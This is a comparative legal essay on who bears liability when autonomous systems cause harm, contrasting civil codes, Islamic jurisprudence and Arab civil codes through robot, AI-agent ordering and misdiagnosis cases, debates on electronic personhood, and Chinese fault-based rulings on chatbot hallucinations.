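# Who answers for autonomous systems in civil law, Islamic jurisprudence and Arab legal scholarship

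## Three legal traditions and three test cases

An autonomous system is a machine or program that selects its own actions within a task, without a human deciding each one. Examples include delivery robots and AI agents, which are programs that buy, write or send things for the people who run them. When such a system injures a passer-by or places an order that nobody wanted, a court must either hold a person responsible or leave the loss with whoever suffered it. Courts in Paris, Cairo and Riyadh use different legal sources from courts in London or New York. Between them, they draw on the civil law of Europe and East Asia, Islamic jurisprudence, and the codes and scholarship of the Arab countries, which mix the two.

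### Civil codes

A civil code is a single statute whose numbered articles set out the rules between private persons on contracts, property and compensation for harm. Civil law is the family of legal systems built on such codes, with roots in Roman law. It includes the systems of France, Germany, Japan, China and Egypt.

The articles tend to be short and general. Drafters wrote a rule about harm instead of listing its possible causes, and left judges to apply it to carts, then lorries, then robots. A judge starts from the text, and earlier judgments carry weight but do not bind the way an English precedent does. Professors write commentaries that go through the code article by article and argue about what each should mean, and judges read them.

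Civil codes usually have a rule for cases that no article fits. Under article 1 of Egypt's code, in the English text of Andersen's *Law No. 131 of 1948 Concerning the Issuance of the Civil Code* (1948), legislation governs every matter it addresses "explicitly or implicitly". Failing that, the judge turns to custom, then to the principles of Islamic Sharia (the divine law of Islam), then to natural law and equity, which are broad enough that the judge always has some basis for a decision. For machines, though, the word "implicitly" probably matters more than these other sources. A general article on harm covers a robot by implication, so a judge may never need to look beyond legislation.

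### Fiqh and the Majalla

Fiqh is Islamic jurisprudence, the rules that Muslim jurists derive from the Quran, the Prophet's example and legal reasoning. It was made by scholars, not a legislature. The encyclopedia entry *Islamic Countries, Influence of European Private Law* (Max-EuP 2012) describes it as a kind of case law that grew out of scholars' rulings on particular problems, to which later generations added textbooks, commentaries and legal opinions (fatwas). The old books had no general part, so anyone with a new problem had to search them for a comparable case. This method is closer to English law than to the French code, with scholars in the place of judges. A jurist who had to rule on a delivery robot would look for the most similar old case, perhaps one about a straying animal or a well dug in a road.

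Jurists belong to schools, each with its own settled positions. The four Sunni schools are the Hanafi, Maliki, Shafi'i and Hanbali. Shia jurists have their own tradition, which is the source of most of Iran's civil code. The schools differ on many details, so there may be four or five Islamic rules on a single point. Fiqh also covers far more than a civil code does, because it includes worship (*ibadat*) as well as dealings between people (*mu'amalat*). Only the rules on dealings determine who pays for an accident.

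Jurists condensed the mass of cases into maxims, short formulas such as "certainty is not dispelled by doubt" or "custom is an arbitrator". A maxim seldom settles a dispute alone, but it gives the reasoning a starting point. For example, one maxim is that freedom from liability is the normal state. So if one man destroys another's goods and they disagree about the value, the destroyer's figure stands until the owner proves a higher one.

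In the eighth century Ibn al-Muqaffa', who served the caliph al-Mansur, proposed codifying this material, but the scholars blocked the proposal because they did not want to lose their monopoly on interpreting the law. Eleven centuries later, between 1869 and 1876, an Ottoman commission under Ahmed Cevdet Pasha issued the Majalla, whose 1,851 numbered articles restate the Hanafi rules on contracts, harm and court procedure. Ninety-nine maxims appear near the beginning. The Majalla put Islamic law into a European form, which gave judges one answer where the jurists had offered several.

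### The Arab codes

Egypt never applied the Majalla. It instead adopted codes based on French law, one in 1875 for the mixed courts, which heard cases involving foreigners, and another in 1883 for the national courts. The code that replaced both took effect on 15 October 1949. Its main drafter was Abd al-Razzaq al-Sanhuri (1895–1971), an Egyptian professor and judge who had studied in Lyon. He drew on Egyptian court decisions, European codes and fiqh. Max-EuP 2012 traces the right of pre-emption, which lets certain people buy a property ahead of an outside buyer, to fiqh, and the approach to interpreting a party's declared intention to German law. It describes the articles on harm between strangers as a literal reproduction of French law.

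Scholars disagree about how Islamic the code is. Aceris Law's *Introduction to Islamic Law*, a law firm's paper, quotes the view that the code largely reconciled European and Islamic jurisprudence. Ayoub (2022), in *A Theory of a State?*, argues that al-Sanhuri was "a committed comparatist, not a reformer of Islamic law". This dispute matters less when a robot injures somebody, because the relevant part of the code is drawn from French law.

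More than ten states, including Syria, Libya and Algeria, adopted the Egyptian code with or without changes. Courts across the Arab world also consult al-Sanhuri's commentary on it, which runs to about 12,500 pages, when they interpret their own codes or find gaps in them.

Jordan's code of 1976 and the Emirati code of 1985 lean further towards fiqh. In *The Effect of the Mecelle on Theories of Contract and Tort*, Nouri Khater, a law professor at United Arab Emirates University, found that the Emirati articles on harm followed the Ottoman Majalla (Mecelle in Turkish). Jordan's code repealed the Majalla only where the two conflict, according to *The Jordanian Civil Code*, a summary by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP).

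The two groups of codes are related. Emory University's *Jordan, Hashemite Kingdom of* traces the Jordanian code to Syrian legislation, which followed Egypt's. The codes share much of their structure but differ in some areas, including the law of harm.

The Emirates have since replaced their code. The old one, the UAE Government's *Federal Law No. (5) of 1985* (1985), required judges to look first to the Maliki and Hanbali schools when legislation did not settle a question, and only then to the Shafi'i and Hanafi. The UAE Government's *Federal Decree by Law No. (25) of 2025* (2025), in force since 1 June 2026, drops this ranking and has the court choose whichever solution in the Sharia best serves the public interest. Harding (2026), in *The 2026 UAE Civil Code*, compared the Arabic texts article by article and found equivalents for all but three of the 42 old articles of maxims and rules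 of interpretation. Judges must still use the principles of Islamic jurisprudence to interpret legislation. As Ayoub recounts, al-Sanhuri argued in 1929 that Muslim heads of state should apply Islamic law through independent reasoning, without tying themselves to one school. Emirati judges now have something like that freedom, though their code belongs to a different branch of the Arab civil codes from his.

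Saudi Arabia was the last of the large Arab states to codify its civil law, and until then its judges worked directly from fiqh. The new code, the *Civil Transactions Law* (Bureau of Experts at the Council of Ministers, 2023, official translation), has 721 articles. Its layout, which moves from contract to harmful acts to unjust enrichment, would be familiar to a French lawyer. The second-to-last article lists 41 maxims, most of which a nineteenth-century Hanafi judge would recognise.

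These codes send a judge to different places when no article applies:

| Code | In force | Where the judge looks next, in order |
|---|---|---|
| Egypt, 1948 | since October 1949 | custom; principles of Sharia; natural law and equity |
| Emirates, 1985 | until the end of May 2026 | Sharia, by ranked schools; custom |
| Emirates, 2025 | since June 2026 | Sharia, any school; custom; natural law and justice |
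| Saudi Arabia, 2023 | since late 2023 | the 41 maxims; the Sharia rules most consistent with the code |

Scholars in the region write about both French civil law and Islamic jurisprudence, often together. The Aceris Law paper is typical. It explains the Emirati rules on harm using French theories of causation and a passage from al-Sarakhsi, a medieval Hanafi jurist.

### The common-law baseline

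Common law, the English and American legal family built largely on court precedent, has three main ways to assign liability for accidents. In negligence, the victim must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, fell short of it and so caused the damage. Under vicarious liability, an employer pays for wrongs that employees commit in their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. Under product liability, a producer pays for damage from a defective product without the victim having to prove carelessness. In the University of York's *The liability of robotic and autonomous systems* (2020), the lawyer Tarek Nakkach compared these rules with Emirati and European law. He thought negligence was hard to prove against an autonomous system, and concluded that consumer protection rules are better suited but still leave a gap. Both traditions apply within Dubai, where the financial centre uses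 common law and the rest of the city uses the Emirati code, so a delivery robot could come under a different legal system when it crosses a road.

### Compensation, punishment and blame

An accident can raise separate questions of compensation, punishment and moral blame. The victim claims compensation, which shifts the loss to another person, and the amount depends on the size of the loss. The state punishes an offender on behalf of society, with a fine or imprisonment. Moral blame depends on whether someone acted badly, which a modern civil court need not decide before ordering payment.

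Fiqh gives moral blame a more formal place. Aceris Law explains that jurists reach two judgments on each human act, an earthly one about its outward form and effects and a religious one about the intention behind it. In the paper's example, two people own a house and one has gone away. In religious terms, the other should not rent it out, because he has no right to dispose of someone else's property. A judge, however, will let him do so as long as nobody objects. Because the two judgments can differ, a finding that someone must pay need not imply that he sinned.

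Lawyers also separate contract from harm between strangers. The parties to a contract choose their duties, and someone who breaks one owes the other side compensation. Strangers owe each other only the duty that the law places on everybody, not to damage others. English lawyers call a breach of this duty a tort, and the term in the Arab codes is "harmful act". Classical fiqh has neither term, but its jurists measured the two kinds of loss differently. They based compensation for a broken contract on the agreement and the gain the parties expected from it. For damage to a stranger's property, they considered the property itself, and the person responsible had to replace it with something similar.

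### Three cases

Three invented cases put these notions to work.

In the robot case, a well-maintained delivery robot swerves on the pavement and injures a pedestrian, who has 40,000 in medical costs. The pedestrian has no contract with the operator, the firm that deploys and runs the robot. Besides the operator, the pedestrian might sue the manufacturer or the company that wrote the software.

In the order case, which involves no injury, a trader's AI agent orders 1,000 units of a product when the trader wanted 10. The supplier sees an ordinary order and accepts it. The law has to decide whose promise the order was, if anyone's. If it binds the trader, he pays for 990 units he has no use for. If it does not, the supplier may have packed and shipped them for nothing.

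In the diagnosis case, a hospital's system misses a tumour on a scan, the doctor relies on the result, and the patient's treatment starts late. This time a human decision comes between the system's error and the harm, and the patient may well have a contract with the hospital, so both kinds of claim are possible. Proof is also harder than in the robot case, because the tumour was already there and the patient has to show what an earlier diagnosis would have changed.

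In all three cases, every human involved may have behaved properly. The operator serviced the robot on schedule and the manufacturer tested it, the trader gave a clear instruction, and the doctor used a tool that the hospital had good reason to trust. If only wrongdoers pay, the pedestrian is left with the 40,000 bill, which seems harsh when the operator was earning money from the robot and the pedestrian was only walking past. But a rule that makes the operator pay takes money from someone who did nothing wrong, and the same rule in the diagnosis case might push a hospital to drop a system that finds more tumours than its doctors unaided.

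Real accidents are rarely this clear-cut. Investigators often find a skipped update or an ambiguous instruction, which makes the case an ordinary dispute about carelessness that any of these traditions can handle. The University of York post places the gap at full autonomy, where no human is liable and nobody can trace a defect to the manufacturer. The size of that gap depends on how much a legal system requires the victim to prove beyond the injury.

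## Whether a machine can be a legal person

If nobody did anything wrong in the robot case, one way to compensate the pedestrian is to make the robot itself liable for the 40,000. The robot would need legal personality, the capacity to hold rights and owe duties in its own name.

### Persons in the civil codes

The codes have two kinds of person. Every human being is a natural person from birth. A juristic person is an organisation, such as a company, that legislators treat as a person for some purposes. A company owns its lorries, signs contracts in its own name and can outlive its founders. When one of its lorries knocks somebody down, the victim sues the company, and the shareholders normally don't have to pay from their own money.

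Companies have no body or feelings and cannot marry, but legislators give them legal personality because trade is easier when a business can own things and owe debts separately from its investors. Legislators can also decide how much of it to grant. Mocanu (2022), in *Gradient Legal Personhood for AI Systems*, uses a "bundle theory", which treats legal personhood as a collection of separate rights and duties rather than a single quality that one has or lacks.

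Article 52 of Egypt's civil code lists the juristic persons: the state, endowments, companies, associations, and any group of persons or property to which a statute gives the status. Under article 53, each has its own property, capacity to act within set limits, the right to sue, and a representative who expresses its will. Robots are not on the list, but parliament could add them by statute, probably as a group of property made up of the robot and a sum of money.

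Until a legislature grants robots legal personality, they are things in law. Vermeys (2018), in *La responsabilité civile du fait des agents autonomes*, reasons that under Quebec's civil law autonomous agents must be things because they have no legal personality, and that they are property because people can own them. An Egyptian or French judge would presumably reason the same way.

### Dhimma, capacity and taklif

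Muslim jurists divide personality into parts. The *dhimma*, which a person has from birth, is the capacity to hold rights and debts. *A Jurisprudential Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Islam* (Ashaari, Subri and colleagues, 2026) defines the two kinds of legal capacity (*ahliyya*) and then applies them to machines. Someone with capacity for obligation (*ahliyyat al-wujub*) can have rights and duties, even if he cannot yet act on them. Someone with capacity for performance (*ahliyyat al-ada'*) can validly act on them himself, for example by signing a sale contract. *Taklif*, which means being answerable before God and the law, requires reason and maturity, and the paper adds free will and moral awareness.

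A newborn girl who inherits a shop owns it, and if her guardian hires a builder to mend the roof, she owes the builder. The guardian signs the contract because she lacks capacity for performance. She also lacks taklif (accountability under religious law), so nobody blames her if the bill is paid late, but she still owes the money.

This example weakens a common argument against legal personhood for robots. Showing that a robot has no mind shows that it has no taklif, but a baby can owe 40,000 without reason or will. Opponents must also show that a robot has no dhimma, and they usually argue that Islamic law gave the dhimma to human beings. That argument depends largely on whether anything else has ever had one.

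Jurists have argued about whether the public treasury (*bayt al-mal*) and the endowment (*waqf*) have a dhimma. To create an endowment, an owner permanently gives up property, such as a row of shops, so that the rent supports a school or a mosque. Suppose the endowment's administrator borrows money to repair the shops. One can hold that the endowment owes the lender, which means it has a dhimma, or that the administrator owes the lender and recovers the money from the rent, in which case the endowment doesn't need one.

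IslamicMarkets' *The Principle of Limited Liability* accepts that fiqh never dealt with the juridical person in its modern form, but infers the basic concept from precedents, beginning with the endowment. It also compares a bankrupt company with a man who dies in debt, since the creditors of both may go unpaid. A questioner on IslamQA attributes this reasoning to Muhammad Taqi Usmani, a Pakistani jurist and former judge, whose other precedents include the treasury and an estate left in debt. The questioner adds that Usmani offered these as initial thoughts and wanted more research.

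The economist Kuran (2016), in *The Absence of the Corporation in Islamic Law*, finds that classical Islamic law recognised only natural persons, and he describes the endowment as an unincorporated trust. On his account, the early jurists wanted to build a single community and had no use for a legal form that might help factions organise. He and Usmani could both be right, because Usmani describes what a modern jurist may infer from the classical rules, not what the early jurists themselves recognised.

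The codes have largely settled the matter for Arab courts. Article 53 of Egypt's code gives every juristic person an independent financial dhimma, and uses that word. Ashaari and colleagues also accept that companies are persons in fiqh, but they oppose personality for machines because a company has human representatives and a structure of responsibility, whereas an AI system is a technical device that depends entirely on people to operate.

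### Electronic persons

In a resolution on robots and civil law, the European Parliament (2017) asked the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, to consider six ways of handling liability. Five were financial arrangements, such as compulsory insurance, compensation funds and a public register linking each robot to its fund. The sixth was a special legal status "in the long run", under which at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots would be "electronic persons" and would have to compensate for any damage they caused. The Parliament added that, for now, a human had to be responsible.

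Applied to the robot case, the argument for electronic persons has four steps:

1. The robot acted, because it chose to swerve.
2. No human controlled that choice.
3. Somebody must compensate the pedestrian.
4. A robot with assets of its own could do so, and therefore it should.

In March 2018 Nathalie Nevejans, a law lecturer at the University of Artois, wrote an open letter asking the Commission to drop the idea. Euronews (2018) reported in April that more than 150 experts backed the letter and called the proposed status "ideological and nonsensical and non-pragmatic". By 8 June the letter had 257 signatories, according to RENFORCE Blog's *Legal Status of Robots* (2018), a post by one of them.

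The signatories tested the proposal against existing kinds of legal status. They thought that robots with the legal status of human beings might acquire human rights, which would contradict the European Convention on Human Rights. This objection seems misdirected, since a legislator can make a robot liable for debts without giving it a right to family life. The signatories also rejected the company as a model because, as UP' Magazine quotes them, a legal person needs natural persons behind it to represent and direct it. That is a fair description of companies, but it would not rule out legal personhood for a robot with a human manager, much as an endowment has its administrator.

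Other objections are to the four steps themselves. A robot has no will, so opponents deny that its swerve was an act in any legal sense. The Parliament had defined autonomy as the ability to take decisions and carry them out without external control. The signatory on the RENFORCE Blog replies that by this measure even the Game of Life, a computer grid whose cells switch on and off by a few simple rules, takes decisions. The objection has force against blaming a robot or punishing it, which is a matter for criminal law. It has less force against making the robot a debtor, because the baby and the endowment both have debts without willing them.

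Whether anyone was in control depends on what "control" means. Nobody steered the robot when it swerved, but the operator controlled the risk of a swerve by sending robots onto a busy pavement and choosing the street and the hour, and the software company trained the system that picked the path. At a seminar in Utrecht in May 2018, the researchers Roeland de Bruijn and Madeleine de Cock Buning argued that the human involvement in such machines can still be traced. The New Technologies Formation of the Commission's expert group on liability came to a similar view in 2019, finding that harm from even fully autonomous technology generally results from risks attributable to existing people or companies. Where it does not, the group preferred giving individuals new duties to creating a new category of person.

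The expert group starts from the old civil-law rule that a loss stays with whoever suffers it unless there is a convincing reason to move it to someone else. Many people will think the injured pedestrian has such a reason. But that is a reason to make somebody pay, and the operator can already do so, so it is not a reason to make the machine a legal person.

The robot has no assets unless a human provides them. The expert group notes that a legislator could in theory create a person that has only obligations, but this would be useless in practice because a debtor needs assets to pay from. Suppose, then, that the operator puts 25,000 into a fund for the robot. The pedestrian recovers 25,000 and is 15,000 short, while the operator has limited its loss in advance. The group expected victims to go after whoever profits from the machine, as creditors sometimes do with the owners of an empty company.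 If the fund or an insurance policy covers the whole 40,000, the pedestrian is fully compensated, but the group called the robot's personality "a mere formality" in that case.

If the fund is too small, a manufacturer could also use the robot to shield itself from liability. Gizmodo reported that critics feared the Parliament's plan would let manufacturers escape responsibility. The Parliament had partly anticipated this by asking that future rules not restrict compensation for harm other than property damage merely because a non-human agent had caused it, which would protect the injured pedestrian. But its six options also included limited liability for manufacturers, owners and others who paid into a compensation fund, and the resolution did not explain how to reconcile this with its request.

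The idea went no further in the EU. The expert group concluded that autonomous systems did not need personality for liability purposes, though it took no position on whether an AI could sit on a company's board. In October 2020 the Parliament itself, in a new resolution on civil liability for AI, called legal personality for AI systems unnecessary. Sybe de Vries questioned at the Utrecht seminar whether the EU could have created electronic persons, and the blog's author thought that a wholly new EU civil law regime for robots would be difficult to achieve. Outside Europe, Chinese courts have refused to treat AI as a legal subject.

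### Partial legal capacity

Some German lawyers find the choice between thing and person too crude. Gruber's *Legal Subjects and Partial Legal Subjects* starts from the intermediate stages of legal capacity that German law already has. An unborn child, for instance, can inherit if it is later born alive. Schirmer's *Teilrechtsfähigkeit for Autonomous Systems* (2019) proposes a "halfway" status of this kind, called partial legal capacity, for machines.

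In *Digital Personhood* (2018), Gunther Teubner, an emeritus professor of private law in Frankfurt, proposes giving software agents only the legal capacities their role requires. An agent that makes contracts would be a legal representative, acting on its own authority but in the name of the person it works for. In accident cases, a court would treat the machine's own misbehaviour as a breach of duty, and the company using the machine would be liable.

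Teubner avoids the problem of the empty fund by giving the robot enough legal personality to commit a breach and making the operator pay the damages. The pedestrian would no longer have to find a careless employee, but would still have to show that the robot behaved badly, so the court would need a standard of good behaviour for robots. If the robot swerved to avoid a child who had run in front of it, the operator might well owe nothing.

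In Teubner's scheme, only autonomous software would qualify, meaning software that pursues its own goals and makes decisions nobody can predict rather than reacting to a stimulus in a fixed way. Courts may find this distinction hard to apply, because a robot's manufacturer and operator would each have an interest in describing it differently, depending on who would pay if it counted as autonomous.

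Teubner proposes separate solutions for cases where no one can isolate the machine's decision. When people and software work closely together, he would treat the human-machine association as a single unit. In the diagnosis case, the patient could base a claim on the combined conduct of the doctor and the system, without having to prove how much of the error each was responsible for. When many systems interlock, so that a robot's route depends on several other firms' programs, he would have the law define a risk pool and make the pool liable without looking for an individual actor. Both solutions still depend on funding, because an association or a pool can pay out only what its human and corporate members have put in.

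### The Fiqh Academy and the scholars before it

The International Islamic Fiqh Academy is a council of jurists under the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation, an association of Muslim states. Its rulings carry weight with muftis and legislators but do not bind courts. The International Islamic Fiqh Academy's *Resolution No. 258 (3/26) Artificial Intelligence* (2025) came out of a session in Doha from 4 to 8 May 2025. It makes the development and use of AI permissible by default, on six conditions:

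- Its purpose, funding and results are lawful.
- It brings benefit and prevents harm.
- It does not insult religions or their symbols.
- It protects information, rights and freedoms.
- It does not threaten the security of individuals, society or the state.
- Its use is honest, documented and transparent.

None of these conditions determines who pays for an accident. The council did recommend a study of whether Islamic law allows AI to have legal personality, but as of early December 2026, nineteen months later, the Academy does not appear to have published one. Legal scholars have continued to study the question. This year, *Problems of granting legal personality to artificial intelligence* (Al-Ajili, Faisal and Ahmed, 2026) examined it in Iraq, and *The Legal Personality of Artificial Intelligence Robots* (Al-Dajani, 2026) examined it in Saudi Arabia. *The Legal Nature of Artificial Intelligence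 and Related Sharia Rulings* (Almazrouei, Samudin and colleagues, 2026) compared Emirati law with fiqh.

The recommendation is more open than most of the papers before the council. Ashaari and colleagues reviewed all 33, by authors from 20 countries. Eight papers dealt mainly with capacity, and the reviewers report that all eight authors denied that AI has taklif, a dhimma or either kind of capacity. Shauqi Allam, Egypt's Grand Mufti until 2024, took the firmest position, ruling out fresh legal reasoning (*ijtihad*) on the point. Qism Allah Ahmad of Sudan called AI a mere tool. Al-Khadir Abd al-Baqi Muhammad of Nigeria described it as a technical cause of harm for which humans remain answerable.

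The eight did not agree as closely as their unanimity suggests. Muhammad Akram Laldin of Malaysia, one of the eight, set out three possibilities: AI has no capacity at all, it has a limited capacity for obligation, or it could reach capacity for performance in certain contexts. He wanted jurists, technologists and lawyers to work on the question together. On his approach, jurists might recognise what AI does in commercial dealings, such as managing assets or carrying out automated contracts, but not in matters that require intention and moral awareness. Samar al-Sa'fi of Tunisia was also fairly open to recognising AI's functions within limits.

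Badr al-Hasan al-Qasimi of India went furthest. In a paper on responsibility and compensation, he cautiously suggested juristic personality for AI, the status companies have, but kept the principle that responsibility needs an identifiable human or institution.

Outside the Academy, Najla Abdul Majeed of Al-Azhar University's women's college in Asyut, Egypt, argues against legal personality for robots. *The impact of artificial intelligence (AI) in felony on oneself and money* (Abdul Majeed, 2024) classes autonomous robots with other machines and inanimate objects, which have neither capacity nor a dhimma. She thinks this fits the texts of Islamic law, which give both to human beings.

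The opponents rely heavily on the argument that a machine has no mind, but a baby can owe a builder money, which shows the limits of that argument. Their claim that only humans have a dhimma is stronger, but it is hard to reconcile with companies unless one adds, as Ashaari and colleagues do, that a company has people behind it. A legislator could put people behind a robot too. The opponents can still ask why a legislator would do this if those people could simply owe the money themselves.

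Ashaari and colleagues criticize most of the papers for lumping together narrow AI, such as a spam filter, and general AI that could reason and learn like a person. They would deny taklif even to a general AI, because it would still be a human creation without a soul. The trader's agent in the order case falls somewhere between narrow and general AI, and the distinction does not help much in deciding who owes the supplier.

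### Who would pay for the robot

If the robot were a full electronic person, the pedestrian would claim against the robot and collect from its fund or insurer. The operator would probably have filled the fund or paid the premiums, and would pass some of the cost on to customers. Roman law and fiqh had a similar arrangement, in which a slave traded with a fund his master provided. Under Teubner's proposal, the operator would pay directly if the swerve counted as misbehaviour.

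Those who reject legal personality for machines would hold a human or a company liable, but they disagree on which one. Allam would hold the user liable for carelessness and the manufacturer liable for a defective system. For self-driving cars, Abdul Majeed assigns liability to whoever was negligent, whether the passenger, the manufacturer or the rental firm. Laldin would spread responsibility in layers across creators, owners, users and developers, an approach his reviewers compare to strict liability. Even al-Qasimi, who raised the idea of an AI with juristic personality, would have the manufacturer or the user pay compensation.

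In the robot case, the operator was careful and nobody can point to a defect, so Allam's rule would probably leave the pedestrian with the whole bill of 40,000. Ahmad al-Haddad of the Emirates, another scholar at Doha, compares the owner or operator of an AI system to the rider of an animal, who is liable for the harm it does under his control. By that analogy, the operator would pay. Allam and al-Haddad both regard the robot as a tool.

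## Fault: liability for doing wrong

Allam would make a careless user pay, and the civil codes start from much the same idea. Under fault liability, a defendant owes compensation only if they behaved wrongly. The codes have stricter rules for particular things and activities, but a victim who cannot use them has to show that somebody was at fault.

### The articles on fault

Under article 1240 of the French code, when any human act harms another, the person "by whose fault" it happened must repair the harm. Article 163 of Egypt's code opens with "every fault" and requires whoever commits a harmful one to pay compensation. Article 120 of the Saudi code has nearly the same sentence. Article 1165 of China's code makes a person who "through fault" infringes someone else's civil rights or interests liable for the damage caused.

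All four articles are very broad: the victim has to show fault, damage and a causal link between them, and almost any kind of damage counts. German drafters were more cautious. Section 823 of their code applies to someone who "intentionally or negligently" injures another person's life, body, health, freedom, property or a similar right, a list that does not include financial loss alone. The injured pedestrian and the patient with the tumour could both use section 823, but the supplier in the order case, who has lost only the cost of packing and shipping, would normally have to rely on contract law. A French or Egyptian judge could at least consider the supplier's claim for fault.

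Section 823 also makes it a wrong to break a statute that protects other people. If the legislature set a speed limit for pavement robots, an operator who ignored it would usually be at fault for that reason alone.

Judges generally compare the defendant's conduct with what a reasonable person would have done in the same position. French law called this person the *bon père de famille*, the good father of a family, until a 2014 law replaced the term with "reasonable person". The German code refers to the care that ordinary dealings require. The defendant's own limitations matter little. A new robot operator who does her best is still at fault if a competent operator would have kept the robot indoors that day.

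The law treats a robot as a thing, so the robot cannot be at fault. The judge looks for a human decision that a reasonable person would not have made, such as skipping a software update or ignoring reports that the robot had swerved before. The injury alone does not prove that anyone made such a decision.

### Who has to prove it

Normally the victim must prove fault, which is hard when the operator holds the evidence. A legislature can reverse the burden with a presumption of fault, under which the court assumes that the defendant was careless unless the defendant proves otherwise.

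In *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes*, Zhao, a partner at the law firm Rimon, describes three levels of liability in China's civil code. Under ordinary fault liability, the victim must prove fault, while under presumed fault, the defendant must disprove it. Under no-fault liability, the defendant is liable even if it was not careless. The last two apply only where a statute provides for them. China's personal information law, for example, presumes fault, so a company that mishandles someone's data must show that it was not to blame.

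If the pedestrian sues and the robot's maintenance log has vanished, the pedestrian probably loses under ordinary fault liability, because there is no evidence of carelessness. Under presumed fault the operator probably loses instead, because it cannot prove that it took care. If the log survives and shows that staff did every check on time, the operator wins under either rule. A presumption of fault therefore helps victims who lack evidence, but not those whose opponent can show it was careful.

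### The invented campus

The Hangzhou Internet Court, which hears online disputes, applied ordinary fault liability to a chatbot in a case that drew wide attention in China. In June 2025 a user asked the chatbot about admissions to a university, and its answer described a campus that did not exist. When he objected, it kept generating answers that described the campus as real. It also generated a promise to pay him 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) if the information was wrong, and a suggestion that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued in that court, claiming 9,999 yuan from the company that ran the chatbot.

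CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026), by two lawyers at the firm King & Wood Mallesons, dates the judgment to December 2025. Ivy Liang of the law firm Gowling WLG dates it to January 2026, but the earlier date is more likely because the court announced on 29 December that the judgment had taken legal effect.

The user relied first on the promise. The court held that an AI system cannot make a binding declaration of its own, because Chinese law recognises only natural persons, legal persons and unincorporated organisations as civil subjects. It also held that the promise was not the company's, because the program was not the company's agent, representative or messenger, and there was no evidence that the company had set it up to offer compensation. The court added that the user could not reasonably rely on such a promise, given how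 unpredictable the output of these systems is. This reasoning concerns an offer that a company's chatbot made without anyone planning it. Contract law deals with the separate question of whether a trader is bound by an order from an agent he sent out to buy things.

The user also argued that the false information had wronged him, so the court had to choose a standard of liability. Chinese law makes producers liable for defective products even when they are not at fault. The court decided that the chatbot was a service, not a product, because its output has no standardised, stable quality that anyone could inspect. According to Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors*, the court also reasoned that generating text is not generally a high-risk activity, that developers have limited control over the answers, and that strict liability could hold back innovation. The user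 therefore had to prove fault under article 1165.

The court then considered how careful the company needed to be. It required strict review of illegal and harmful content but much less care over accuracy. Under the Chinese rules on generative AI, a provider must take effective measures to improve reliability but does not have to guarantee it. People ask a general chatbot about all kinds of things, and the court thought that no company could yet check every answer.

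A provider must, however, warn users in a prominent place that the answers come from AI and may be wrong. For questions that affect somebody's safety or property, it must add an explicit warning at the right moment. It must also use industry-standard technical safeguards, so that its system is at least as reliable as the market average. Systems for healthcare, counselling or emotional companionship must meet a higher standard.

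The company had put notices on its welcome page, in the user agreement and on the chat screen. It had completed the state's security filing and showed that it used several layers of safeguards. The court found no fault and dismissed the claim, and neither side appealed.

The market average is a weak benchmark for a new technology, because if all chatbots invented campuses at the same rate, none of the companies would be at fault. The case was also easy because the user had not acted on the false information and had lost nothing. He would have failed even under strict liability, which still requires damage. The judgment is therefore better evidence of how the court thinks about fault than of how it would treat someone with a real loss. The King & Wood lawyers call it an open question what care the court would demand if a hallucination led to a user's death.

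However, a court held the provider liable in another case, where a chatbot had invented criminal charges, according to *Technology Is Not a "Get-Out Card"* (2026), an article in the Chinese courts' own newspaper, People's Court Daily.

### The Supreme People's Court's Opinions

On 7 September 2026 China's highest court made fault the general rule for AI harms across the country. The Supreme People's Court's *Opinions on Adjudicating Disputes Involving Artificial Intelligence in Accordance with the Law* (2026) have 24 articles, nine of them on harm. Under article 3, a judge must apply the fault rule of article 1165 unless a statute expressly provides for presumed fault or no-fault liability. To decide whether someone was at fault, and how seriously, the judge considers:

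- the setting in which the system operates
- its degree of autonomy
- the transparency of the technology and the information about it
- the potential risks and how widely they would be felt
- what developers and providers did to prevent harm, and what was technically possible
- how far the user could foresee and control the harm

The court did not say how to weigh these factors or, in some cases, whether they increase or reduce fault. More autonomy could reduce the operator's fault, because nobody could predict the swerve. It could also increase that fault, because a careful firm takes more precautions with a machine it cannot predict. In *Using the Courts to Fasten AI's "Seat Belt"*, Fang (2026), a law professor in Hangzhou, welcomes the document but thinks the standard for judging fault still needs to be more workable.

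Zhao reports that the court chose fault-based liability because AI is at an early stage and excessive liability could discourage innovation. Shen Weixing, who heads Tsinghua University's institute for AI and law, said in CCTV News's *AI Disputes Now Have a "Yardstick"* (2026) that where there is no fault, nobody needs to bear liability, and enthusiasm for innovation will not suffer.

Shen does not mention that if the operator does not pay the 40,000, the pedestrian does, so accident victims subsidise the industry. It is also hard to tell when the industry will stop being young. *People's Court Daily* puts China's core AI industry at more than 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025.

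In *Fault-Based Liability for Artificial Intelligence Torts*, Wu defends the rule without relying on the industry's age. He argues that calling an activity "high-risk" is not enough to justify strict liability, and that a fault rule lets a court examine what each party did. This helps in the diagnosis case, where a doctor, a hospital and a software company all contributed to the result. It helps the pedestrian less, because the court would only find that everyone had been careful.

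Article 7 covers generative AI that produces content damaging to someone's reputation or privacy. The victim notifies the provider, with proof of identity and some initial evidence. If the provider does not promptly take steps such as stopping the output, it is liable for the resulting harm. A user who deliberately prompts the system to produce such content is also liable.

Chinese law already has a rule like this for online platforms. Si Yanli, one of the court officials who presented the Opinions, said the court extended it to AI because providers cannot foresee what users will type or review every result (Lv 2026, *China's Top Court Issues First AI Judicial Ruling Guidance*). The comparison is imperfect, because a platform carries other people's words, while an AI provider's own system composes the text. The court's adjudication committee, which approved the document, also did not want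 companies to profit without bearing liability. *People's Court Daily* reports that judges may still hold a provider liable without notice when the infringement is obvious.

A notice rule suits a harm that continues, such as a false accusation that a chatbot repeats to everyone who asks. It does little for the pedestrian, who cannot give notice of a swerve before it happens. At most, an earlier complaint about the same robot would help prove that the operator should have known about the danger.

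Article 17 requires judges to guide the parties in producing evidence on the disputed facts and to consult technical experts when needed. After a road accident, a court can require a manufacturer, seller or operator to hand over complete event records from the automated or assisted driving system. Article 17 does not shift the burden of proof, although Ji Xuehong, a car industry researcher, had suggested placing more of it on the side with more information, as Liu Xi (2026) reports in *Last-Second "Buck-Passing" Is History*.

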